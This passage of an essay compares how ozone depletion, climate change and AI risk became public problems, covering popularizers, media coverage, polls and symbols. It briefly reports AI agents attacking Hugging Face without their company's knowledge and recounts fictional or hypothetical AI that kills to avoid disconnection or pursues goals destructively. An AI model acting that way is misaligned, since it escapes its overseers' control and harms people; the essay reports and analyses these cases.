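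Lovelock had called for "a bit of British caution" at the time, but his view was more mixed when Grundmann interviewed him in 1995. He recalled that Rowland had "barnstormed" from town to town, and thought "this isn't the way to do science". He also said that the public and politicians would probably never have taken the matter seriously if everyone had treated it as objectively as he had wanted. He concluded that Rowland was probably right, "because he believed in it".

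That last reason is weak, since sincerity would equally excuse a popularizer whose science was wrong. Rowland's campaign looks justified today largely because later measurements supported him, and his audiences in 1975 could not have known they would. But he gave his audiences a better reason to listen than his sincerity by publishing a mechanism that other chemists could test.

### Hansen in 1986 and 1988

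Rowland testified on June 10 and 11, 1986, at Senate hearings that covered both ozone and climate, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). Hansen, who led NASA's climate modeling group in New York, testified at the same hearings and made much less of an impression.

Besel compared Hansen's 1986 testimony with his testimony in 1987 and 1988. In 1986 Hansen began with the capabilities and limitations of climate models. When he showed a map of predicted warming, Senator John Chafee, the chairman, had to ask him to slow down and explain what the green areas meant. Hansen also warned that nobody could trust the map's geographical details. Chafee asked what he would do about global warming if he were king, and Hansen replied that he would want to understand the problem better before ordering "any dramatic actions". He did not simplify his finding or attach a demand to it. In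 November 1987, on a rainy day, he again dwelt on his models and again attracted little notice.

On June 23, 1988, a sweltering day in Washington, James Hansen opened his Senate testimony with three conclusions. The earth was warmer than at any time in the instrumental record, the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and the warming was already large enough to change the odds of summer heat waves. He mentioned the need for better models in one sentence near the end. Hansen had suggested a summer hearing to Senator Timothy Wirth, who also moved him to the front of the witness list in case the television cameras left early.

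Hansen had also prepared the line "it is time to stop waffling so much" for reporters, but he admits in *1988*, from his draft memoir (Hansen, 2021), that he forgot to use it during the hearing. He gave it to a *New York Times* reporter at the back of the room, and it appeared on the front page the next morning.

Besel attributes much of the difference to Hansen's growing skill with lay audiences, while acknowledging that weather and politics also played a part. But Hansen's message had changed too. In the earlier hearings he predicted that warming would become apparent within a decade or so, and in 1988 he said it had been detected. He reported that the world had warmed by about 0.4°C in two decades, three times the typical year-to-year fluctuation of 0.13°C. His "99 percent confidence" came from his estimate that such a rise had a less than 1 per cent probability of occurring by chance.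 The figure applied to the existence of a warming trend, and he used the vaguer phrase "a high degree of confidence" for its cause. Because the evidence, wording, staging and weather all changed together, the three hearings cannot show how much the wording mattered.

Hansen's 1986 testimony had some success. Besel found one *Washington Post* article on it and none in the *New York Times*, but the Concord Monitor's *30 years ago senate hearings warned climate change* (2016) reports that the hearings as a whole made the *Post*'s front page and that other national papers covered them. Weart cites the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance, who thought the hearings had raised the priority of the greenhouse effect among policymakers. Hansen's first attempt thus helped to reach officials, though he did not reach the public until his third. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect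 rose from 38 per cent in 1981 to 58 per cent in September 1988.

Wider attention brought more misunderstanding. Most news stories wrongly reported that Hansen had blamed that summer's drought on the greenhouse effect. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious about a speculative remark Hansen had made on atmospheric circulation. Hansen now concedes the remark was a mistake, but he refused to clarify it at the time, partly because news of even a minor flaw might have cast doubt on the rest. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, whom colleagues criticized for his public statements, described the difficulty as finding "the balance between being effective and being honest".

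### The popularizers of AI risk

Hinton and Bengio are popularizers of the first type. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, before he led the international assessment.

The best-known writers are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nate Soares. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities.

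These writers fit Hannigan's second type imperfectly, because they helped to create the field whose findings they now report. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the two 2025 works to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good began in 1965 and Bostrom developed. In this argument, a machine that can improve its own design sets off an "intelligence explosion" that produces a superintelligence far beyond human ability, whose goals turn out to be incompatible with human survival. Rowland publicized a mechanism that he had just published in a scientific journal, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky were publicizing an argument years before systems existed that could be used to test much of it. Hinton and Bengio began campaigning publicly later.

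The popularizers' reach is easier to establish than their influence. Bostrom's book and the one by Yudkowsky and Soares both made the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. But sales don't show whether a book persuaded its readers, and an official can read a scenario without believing it.

Politicians can also repeat a claim and change its meaning. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. This is a small example of the hazard Solesbury described, in which someone turns an issue into a less threatening one.

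### An objection to the popular works

El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, posted a paper in November 2025 with one of the more detailed critiques of that year's two works. He argues that nobody had observed any of the events the chain depends on. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then leveled off, and human researchers had devised every major advance in AI system design since 2023. Models' errors fell smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sudden acceleration.

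He also argues that if AI were speeding up its own development, each improvement should become cheaper. But he estimates that annual research spending rose from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He thinks talk of extinction distracts people from the concentration of economic power in a few companies.

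The figures are weaker than they look. Leading models were already scoring around 90 per cent on MMLU, so they could not have gained another 16 points however fast they were improving. The smooth curve has a more serious flaw, because El Louadi plotted predicted error rather than measured performance. He calculated that error from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so his curve could not have shown an acceleration even if one had occurred.

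He also oversimplifies the works. He says both predict almost certain doom or obsolescence within a decade, but *AI 2027* has two endings, and people keep control in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim what would follow if someone built a superintelligence, so the absence of one so far cannot refute them.

El Louadi concedes that data ending in 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration. He also claims that nobody had seen AI systems act strategically on their own. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that claim, although the attack was not a case of self-improvement.

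These replies don't answer his complaint about certainty. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no "may" or "could", whereas the typical respondent to the AI Impacts surveys considered an outcome that bad possible but unlikely. Hansen also expressed more certainty than many of his colleagues in 1988, but he could show them how he had calculated his figure of 99 per cent.

### Warnings from inside the industry

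Rowland taught at a university and Hansen worked for a government agency. Many of those who warn about AI, including Hinton, Kokotajlo and most of the people Palisade interviewed, have worked for the companies that build it. Confidentiality agreements can prevent them from showing what they saw there. Other chemists could repeat Rowland's work, but people who hear a warning from an AI employee often have to take it on trust.

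People usually give extra weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests. That rule is hard to apply to AI companies, because their warnings invite regulation but also advertise how powerful their products are. El Louadi suspects that the largest firms use such warnings to present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety.

Former employees are easier to believe when they make a sacrifice in leaving. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take the equity away. Like Rowland's lost invitations, his refusal is good evidence of sincerity, but it does not show that his forecasts are accurate. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly.

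Those who stay have to explain why they are helping to build something they consider dangerous. A common answer is that less careful rivals would build it anyway. People who give that answer tend to favor rules that bind every company, or a lead for the careful ones, over stopping work at their own company, and this affects what popularizers can demand. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, while El Louadi reads *AI 2027* as a call to prepare for superintelligence. Because these demands differ, an audience persuaded by all of them would still not know what to ask its government for.

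AI risk **meets** the popularizer condition, because identifiable people of both types have turned research and argument into claims that editors print and legislators repeat. This rating does not depend on whether the claims are accurate. But the popularizers lack a shared first demand as simple as the ban on CFCs in spray cans.

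## Media attention: getting covered as real and important

Hannigan's third condition is that the media cover a problem as real and important. A popularizer can supply a clear message and a simple demand, but editors decide whether to print them. Hansen's testimony attracted little notice in November 1987, but seven months later his words were on the front page of the *New York Times*.

### Competition for limited room

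*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) explains why so few problems get much public attention. It treats attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas", such as newspapers, television and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings, so a problem that gets in tends to keep another out. To stay in, it needs fresh drama. Attention in one arena can also lead to attention in another, as when a Senate hearing gives reporters a story and their coverage gives senators a reason to hold another hearing.

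This competition leaves attention very unevenly divided among problems. Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes a summary of the model in which a few problems become celebrities and most stay on the margins. Others fall in between, getting some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups sustain interest in them. *Debating Empirical Questions on the Internet* points out that some claims-makers also start with an advantage. A NASA scientist, for example, has access to Senate hearings that most local campaigners lack.

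The economist Downs (1972) had already offered a different explanation of why attention to problems fades. In his "issue-attention cycle", public interest in a problem rises and then gives way to boredom, whether or not the problem has changed. Hilgartner and Bosk put more weight on competition from other problems and on the difficulty of keeping a problem dramatic. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in a single case, because boredom and competition both lead to fewer articles.

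### The environmental wave of the late 1980s

Ozone depletion and climate change became prominent in American news at about the same time. Mazur and Lee (1993) concluded that the *New York Times*, a few other national news organizations and their sources had put the global environment on the country's agenda, largely by accident. Stories about the ozone hole, global warming, rainforest destruction and species extinction, each with its own constituency, happened to become important together, and every story drew attention to the others.

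That finding complicates the arenas model, under which we would expect four environmental problems to compete for the same space. They may not have competed because editors could treat them as one subject, the global environment, and give it more room at the expense of something else.

Mazur (1998) dates the prominent coverage to 1987–90, although experts had known about all four hazards for years. Coverage then fell and had not recovered by 1996, even though global warming had intensified and the White House was at least ostensibly sympathetic. The amount of coverage was therefore a poor measure of the size of the hazard.

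Public awareness rose sharply during the wave. *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science* (Corbett and Durfee, 2004) cites polls in which 40 per cent of Americans had heard of global warming in 1987 and 86 per cent had in 1990. NASW's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming* describes how the researcher Trumbo measured newspaper column inches, minutes of broadcast coverage and the responses of several publics from 1981 to 1992. All seven of his measures rose together, peaked between 1989 and 1990 and then declined. This pattern fits the idea that coverage creates concern, but it would also appear if concerned readers made editors more interested, or if hot summers affected both coverage and concern.

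### Covered, but as a controversy

A problem can get heavy news coverage and still not seem real to the public. Howland (2006) examined this for both cases in *Good press, bad press*. He sorted the arguments in more than 1,000 articles by the Associated Press, United Press International and the *New York Times* over about 25 years, recording who made each argument, which side it supported and what it was about. He also interviewed seven people who had followed the disputes closely, including an atmospheric scientist, an industry strategist and three environmental reporters.

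Howland found that the timing and structure of the arguments about ozone paralleled the success of the Montreal Protocol in the United States. Arguments about climate remained contested, although the dispute moved from whether the science was legitimate to what governments should do. Climate coverage constantly stressed uncertainty, which weakened calls for action. Howland attributed this to skilled industry lobbying, reporters who tried to balance a confusing controversy, and scientists who could not or would not put their work in context. His comparison cannot show that better coverage would have saved the Kyoto Protocol in America, because reporters cover political fights as well as influence them, and a treaty that industry opposes will produce contentious articles however well reporters do their job.

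Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, put more of the responsibility on the professional norm of balanced reporting. They analyzed coverage from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and argued that this norm had pulled public discussion of global warming away from scientific discussion. If a reporter quotes one scientist on each side, readers can't tell that most scientists agree with one of them. Marisa Dispensa and Brulle (2003), in *Media's social construction of environmental issues*, found that American media presented global warming as controversial and theoretical, while coverage in New Zealand and Finland largely matched the scientific journals. They attribute the difference to the fossil fuel industry's influence in the United States. That is plausible, but the three countries differ in too many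 other ways for the comparison to isolate the industry's effect.

Corbett and Durfee tested how such reporting affects readers. They gave 209 people one of four versions of a news story about global warming, with or without a controversy among scientists and with or without context explaining how the finding fit with earlier research. Readers who got the context but not the controversy were the most certain that global warming was happening. The least certain included both those who read about the controversy without context and those who read the story with neither. Reporters might therefore improve readers' understanding more by adding context than by leaving out the dissenters. The experiment was small and exploratory, and people with strong environmental views seemed less affected by which version they read.

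### A treaty on a fourteenth-place problem

All of this assumes that public attention matters for action, which the political scientist Pielke questions in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, using the history of ozone. In a poll of Americans in December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of respondents expressed "serious concern" about it. The United States had signed the Montreal Protocol a few months before the poll and ratified it a few months after.

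Newspapers had not been pressing the matter either. The *New York Times* ran about 20 stories on ozone depletion in 1982. In every other year between 1977 and 1985, ten leading newspapers in several countries together ran fewer than that. Pielke suggests that the lack of public conflict may even have helped. He also cites a review by Paul Burstein, who found that Congress did what the public supported only about half the time, and that public opposition to a measure influenced Congress much more than public support did.

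Pielke's evidence is convincing for the treaty but less so for the whole history. His newspaper count starts in 1977, after the public campaign against spray cans, and ends in 1985, just as scientists reported the Antarctic loss, so it leaves out the two periods when one would expect the most coverage. Ozone had mass attention early, and that attention produced American rules and a group of officials and scientists who kept working on the problem when the newspapers lost interest.

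The poll also measured priority, and a problem can be well known without being anyone's priority. Someone who worried more about tap water could still approve of a treaty on CFCs. The ozone case therefore fits a weaker version of Hannigan's condition, in which the media must make a problem familiar to the public and credible to decision-makers, but not necessarily a leading public concern. On this version, mass attention matters most when powerful interests resist, because officials need to expect some reward for overruling them. DuPont had stopped opposing a treaty, so American negotiators had less resistance to overcome.

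### How the media have covered AI catastrophe

Decision-makers noticed AI risk in 2023. According to *Big bang, low bar*, people had discussed existential risk from AI in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Reporters covered prominent scientists' warnings at length.

Other coverage that year was dismissive. *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A week later, the *Washington Post* ran an article on how the subject had taken hold at elite universities. The article called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared the claims to religion. Both pieces helped make existential risk better known, but they did not present it as real.

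The AI Impacts surveys found that AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe. A reporter who presents both sides of that dispute is therefore describing it accurately, and one who presented extinction as an established prospect would mislead readers. In climate coverage, by contrast, reporters who quoted a scientist and a contrarian as equals misrepresented the science by manufacturing doubt about a danger that specialists accepted. Coverage of AI risk can't become much firmer until the evidence does, so this condition depends partly on scientific authority.

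By the autumn of 2026, coverage of AI risk had spread beyond the American and British press. The *Los Angeles Times* examined whether there was really a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, and news sites in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Romania reported on surveys of researchers and interviews with insiders. These articles don't show how much coverage the risk gets compared with jobs, deepfakes and bias. Measuring that would take a count like Howland's for ozone and climate.

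### Concern without priority

Public opinion on AI resembles opinion on ozone in 1987. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that in various polls around 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

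Trippenbach and his colleagues work on campaigns to mobilize the public on AI. Two of them are at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but they argue that talking about extinction has not produced sustained mobilization. They cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and stayed very low otherwise. The Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

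As the paper acknowledges, search data are a crude measure because they jump with the news and do not predict lasting activity. People can also support a treaty without ever searching for "AI regulation". These polls and searches all predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so public concern may have changed since.

### Testing which messages move people

The campaigners also tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most likely and which least likely to make the respondent act, for instance by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important. A theme scores zero if respondents pick its messages as most likely and least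 likely about equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last overall. The abstract overstates this result by describing existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, it comes last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

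The test shows that extinction is a weak theme compared with jobs and children, but not that extinction messages fail to move people, since some theme has to come last in a forced choice even if all six would work. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero. Respondents said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did.

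The paper explains the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to information they can connect with their own lives. These are reasonable guesses, but the authors concede they have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms affect messages about AI. Ungar similarly argues that ozone loss frightened people more than climate change did because it was a hot crisis, a danger that people feel is immediate and relevant to everyday life.

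### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings make the opposite complaint, that the warnings work too well and distract people from harms already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

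Participants in three treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the headlines about catastrophe. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they had tested.

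| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

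This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, that a person who worries more about extinction worries less about bias. It does not test the version that follows from Hilgartner and Bosk, because in their model the scarcity is in newspapers, committees and budgets. An editor who runs a story on extinction has less room for one on biased hiring software, while someone reading five headlines doesn't have to give anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. But Mazur and Lee's environmental stories helped one another at the institutional level too.

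Trippenbach and colleagues hope for that kind of reinforcement and take environmental policy as their model, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that the anger could lead only to age limits and parental controls. Coverage of a campaign about present harms cannot count as attention to AI risk, in the sense used here, until the campaign also produces rules aimed at catastrophe.

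AI risk **partly meets** the condition of media attention. Major outlets have covered the danger since 2023 and decision-makers have noticed, but the best-documented peaks in coverage followed particular warnings and incidents, and influential publications have treated the danger as hypothetical. Low public priority does not count heavily against AI risk, since ozone depletion was also a low public priority when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The rating would rise if the 2026 coverage continued after the incidents that prompted it were no longer news.

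## Dramatization: images, metaphors and events

Hannigan's fourth condition is that claims-makers dramatize a problem "in symbolic and visual terms". His examples are mostly images that campaigners produced, such as photographs of clear-cut hillsides on Vancouver Island. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar focused more on the audience, asking why the public responded to ozone depletion but largely failed to respond to global warming, although scientists had issued grave warnings about both.

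### Ungar's explanation

Hilgartner and Bosk had described how problems compete for space in newspapers and legislatures, but said less about the people who read the news. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argued that audiences are most receptive when claims "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". Scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little public attention until the 1988 drought created what he calls a social scare. By the same reasoning, people should lose interest in the claim as they stop worrying about the event.

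Both problems had events, so events could not be the whole explanation. Ungar compared the two problems directly from 1998 onward. His paper *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) starts from the paradox that as specialized knowledge grows, so does everyone's ignorance of it. Nobody can keep up with most of science, so people need a reason to learn about a particular danger, and Ungar thinks the ozone hole gave them two.

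The ozone problem had a bridging metaphor, a familiar image from popular culture that lets non-specialists grasp a technical danger. People could picture the ozone layer as a shield, with CFCs making a hole in it and ultraviolet rays coming through. Anyone who had watched a spaceship lose its shields in *Star Trek* already understood the principle. The metaphor was also accurate enough to reason with, since a weaker shield does mean more rays and more burns. The greenhouse metaphor for climate change is less helpful. Most people think of a greenhouse as a pleasant place to grow tomatoes, and carbon dioxide slowing the escape of heat is harder to picture than rays coming through a hole.

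The other reason was that ozone depletion became a hot crisis, with a concrete risk that people felt in everyday life. He judged that climate change had neither a bridging metaphor nor a hot crisis and remained in "a public limbo".

Ungar later added that ozone loss had set off a "cultural whirlwind", a rapid run of surprising events that moved through many public arenas and gave people something to talk about and act on. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US secretary of the interior, favored hats and sunglasses over an international treaty. Hodel said they had misrepresented him, but the idea became a national joke. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, much closer to large populations. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline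 up to the end of 1995. No such hole appeared that spring. The same year, Canada added a daily ultraviolet forecast to its weather reports.

### How a "thinning" became a "hole"

The 1985 paper by Farman and his colleagues described ozone losses but had no picture of a hole. By the end of that year, scientists and reporters were calling the losses a "hole", a word many accounts credit to Rowland.

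The word "hole" is nearly literal for one layer of the atmosphere but misleading for the whole column. Scientists measure the ozone in a column of air in Dobson units, where 100 units would form a layer one millimeter thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C. By convention, the hole is the area with fewer than 220 units. Even in bad years, the worst-affected places usually still have about 100 units. Within one band of the stratosphere, however, almost all the ozone disappears. Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* puts the loss there at up to 99 per cent within a few years of the hole's discovery.

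Satellite maps gave the ozone hole its shape. NASA scientists printed global ozone measurements from the *Nimbus 7* satellite as maps centered on the South Pole, with a different color for each range of values. This turns a gradient into steps. If the colors change at 220 units, neighboring places with 219 and 221 look different, while places with 221 and 249 may look the same. Readers saw a dark blob with a clear edge over a continent they recognized. The edge was partly real, though. Strong winds circle the pole in winter and isolate the air inside, so ozone changes steeply near the boundary.

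Molina told a meeting of ozone and climate scientists that "we were lucky with the stratospheric ozone problem that something really big happened". He called the hole a smoking gun and recalled that afterward no one questioned the strength of the science. His recollection overstates the agreement, because the cause of the hole remained in dispute for two years. But the map of the hole let people see that something was wrong without following the chemistry.

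At the same meeting, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon pointed to the role of skin cancer. People understood that ozone loss would cause more of it, she said, and "we were talking about impacts in our own time". She thought climate change had nothing as immediate or personal.

The picture showed the hole over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives. Ozone loss over the populated northern mid-latitudes was only a few per cent. For most people in Europe or the United States, time in the sun affected their risk of skin cancer much more than ozone loss did. The shield metaphor connected the Antarctic hole to people's own risk, because a hole anywhere in a shield sounds dangerous to everyone behind it.

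In *WOLF!*, a note for the magazine *Oceanography*, the editor Brooks observed that the ozone hole had "great social currency in airplanes and back yards", although the public seemed to discount its significance. People asked why they should worry about ozone over Antarctica when Los Angeles had too much of it, confusing the stratospheric ozone layer with the ozone in smog. Others had worked out that even under pessimistic forecasts, ultraviolet radiation at high latitudes would barely reach the levels already found at the equator.

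People also applied the metaphor to global warming, which it did not fit. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes a popular belief that the hole lets in more sunlight, which heats the atmosphere and disrupts the climate. In some versions, climate change causes the hole. People who believed this had used the best image available to explain global warming, which supports Ungar's view that warming lacked an image of its own. Their mistake also shows that a metaphor can make people worry about a danger while misleading them about its cause. Banning CFC spray cans would help the climate somewhat, since CFCs are also greenhouse gases, but it would not address carbon dioxide.

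### What the summer of 1988 did for global warming

In the summer of 1988, drought ruined crops across the American Midwest, barges ran aground on the Mississippi, and fires burned more than a third of Yellowstone National Park. Hansen's testimony in June gave reporters a way to connect this weather with the greenhouse effect. In August George H. W. Bush, then campaigning for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *Time* magazine replaced its usual person of the year with the "Endangered Earth".

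Ungar describes that summer's hot crisis as an aborted one. His 1992 paper attributes the decline to "demand attenuation", meaning that people pressed less for action once the scare had passed, and "issue redirection", meaning that concern moved to other matters. The weather contributed to both. The end of the drought left no visible example of the danger, and climate researchers traced the drought largely to unusual sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific. Anyone who had accepted global warming because of the drought now had less reason to believe in it.

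The ozone hole, by contrast, came back every southern spring. Each year scientists could report its size and depth, editors could print a new map beside the old one, and the explanation stayed the same. Advocates of climate action had to wait for another extreme summer, and they could not say how much warming had contributed to it until researchers developed better attribution methods.

Ungar's judgment on climate change has held up less well than his account of 1988. Newspapers around the world increased their coverage of the subject between 2014 and 2021, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic, and no single image comparable to the ozone hole explains the rise. A problem can evidently gain public attention more gradually. His theory also rests mainly on two cases whose outcomes he already knew, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting which claims will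 succeed.

### Spray cans and the case for a weaker condition

The American restrictions on CFCs in spray cans are a harder test of the dramatization condition. The government adopted these first binding rules in the late 1970s, years before anyone had seen an ozone hole, so they did not require a picture of the damage.

Campaigners did have a symbol, the spray can, which they linked to skin cancer. In a 1974 episode of the television comedy *All in the Family*, a character told his wife that her hair spray could destroy the ozone layer. The object was familiar, the personal harm was easy to understand, and people could act the same day. Most of what Ungar found in the later hot crisis was already present, but there had been no dramatic event.

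Public attention to the symbol did not last, but the spray-can rules remained in force. When pollsters asked Americans in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to name their environmental concerns, ozone depletion did not appear on the list. The ozone hole did not immediately make it a leading concern either, since it ranked low in the poll that Pielke cites. The Montreal Protocol therefore did not require a hot crisis, if that means widespread alarm.

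Dramatization is easier to defend as a necessary condition if it requires only that ordinary people have some symbol connecting the danger with a harm they recognize. The symbol need not be a photograph or keep people frightened.

### The machine that rebels

Advocates of action on AI risk started with a metaphor that almost everyone knew. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. People who have never read a paper on AI can use these films to explain what losing control of a machine would mean.

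Ungar's theory suggests this should be a great advantage, and for awareness it probably is. But because the danger itself is the plot of the films, opponents can dismiss AI risk as science fiction without discussing the evidence. Critics couldn't dismiss Rowland's warning about ozone this way, because viewers took only the idea of a shield from *Star Trek*, and the danger to the ozone layer came from chemistry.

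The most famous version also shows the wrong mechanism. Skynet becomes self-aware and treats humanity as its enemy, so a skeptic can reasonably reply that software doesn't hate and that nobody is building armies of robots. Specialists who warn of catastrophe mostly argue that a capable system could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, without malice or consciousness. HAL is closer to this argument. It kills because the astronauts plan to disconnect it, which it believes would endanger the mission, but viewers tend to remember its red eye and calm voice better than its reasons.

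Popularizers have tried other images. Bostrom imagined a system that, told to make paperclips, turns everything within reach into paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the legend of King Midas, who starved because his wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted. Both show how a system could cause harm by doing what it was told, which *The Terminator* does much less well. However, the paperclips sound absurd, and a Greek legend doesn't make the risk feel immediate. Ozone had one image that was familiar, roughly correct and alarming, while several images of AI each have some of these qualities but none yet has all three.

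### Did the incidents of 2026 change public opinion?

A real event could supply what the films lack. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the public care more about AI. This is close to Ungar's argument about receptive audiences.

The best candidate for a dramatizing event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026), neither company knew about it at first. OpenAI disclosed the attack over the summer, and outside investigators published their findings. In September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger issued a warning. Some AI companies then called for a slowdown themselves. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed that news.

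This sequence looks like a cultural whirlwind because it was rapid and surprising, and it spread from computer security to company politics, television and government. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that King Charles spoke of "existential dangers" at a meeting with technology leaders and that the British prime minister raised AI cooperation at the United Nations.

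To judge the effect on opinion, one needs the same question from before and after the attack. Few pollsters had asked one.

| Question | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% more harm (March 2026) | 53% more harm (September 2026) |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% in every poll since March 2026 | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
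| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024) | No identical question |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac) | No identical question | 73% (September 2026) |

The first row is the cleanest comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as little changed since March, and the two-point difference is within the margin of error. The Reuters/Ipsos figure reached its highest level since the series began, but a three-point rise in a poll of 1,277 people could also be due to chance.

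The last two rows seem to show concern about extinction doubling, but the table cannot show how much of the difference the incidents caused. The 46 per cent is the sum of the top two answers in YouGov (2023), a poll of more than 20,000 Americans. The 36 per cent comes from a poll of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Both polls asked about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim. The polling methods also differed, and nearly two years of other developments in AI separate the figures.

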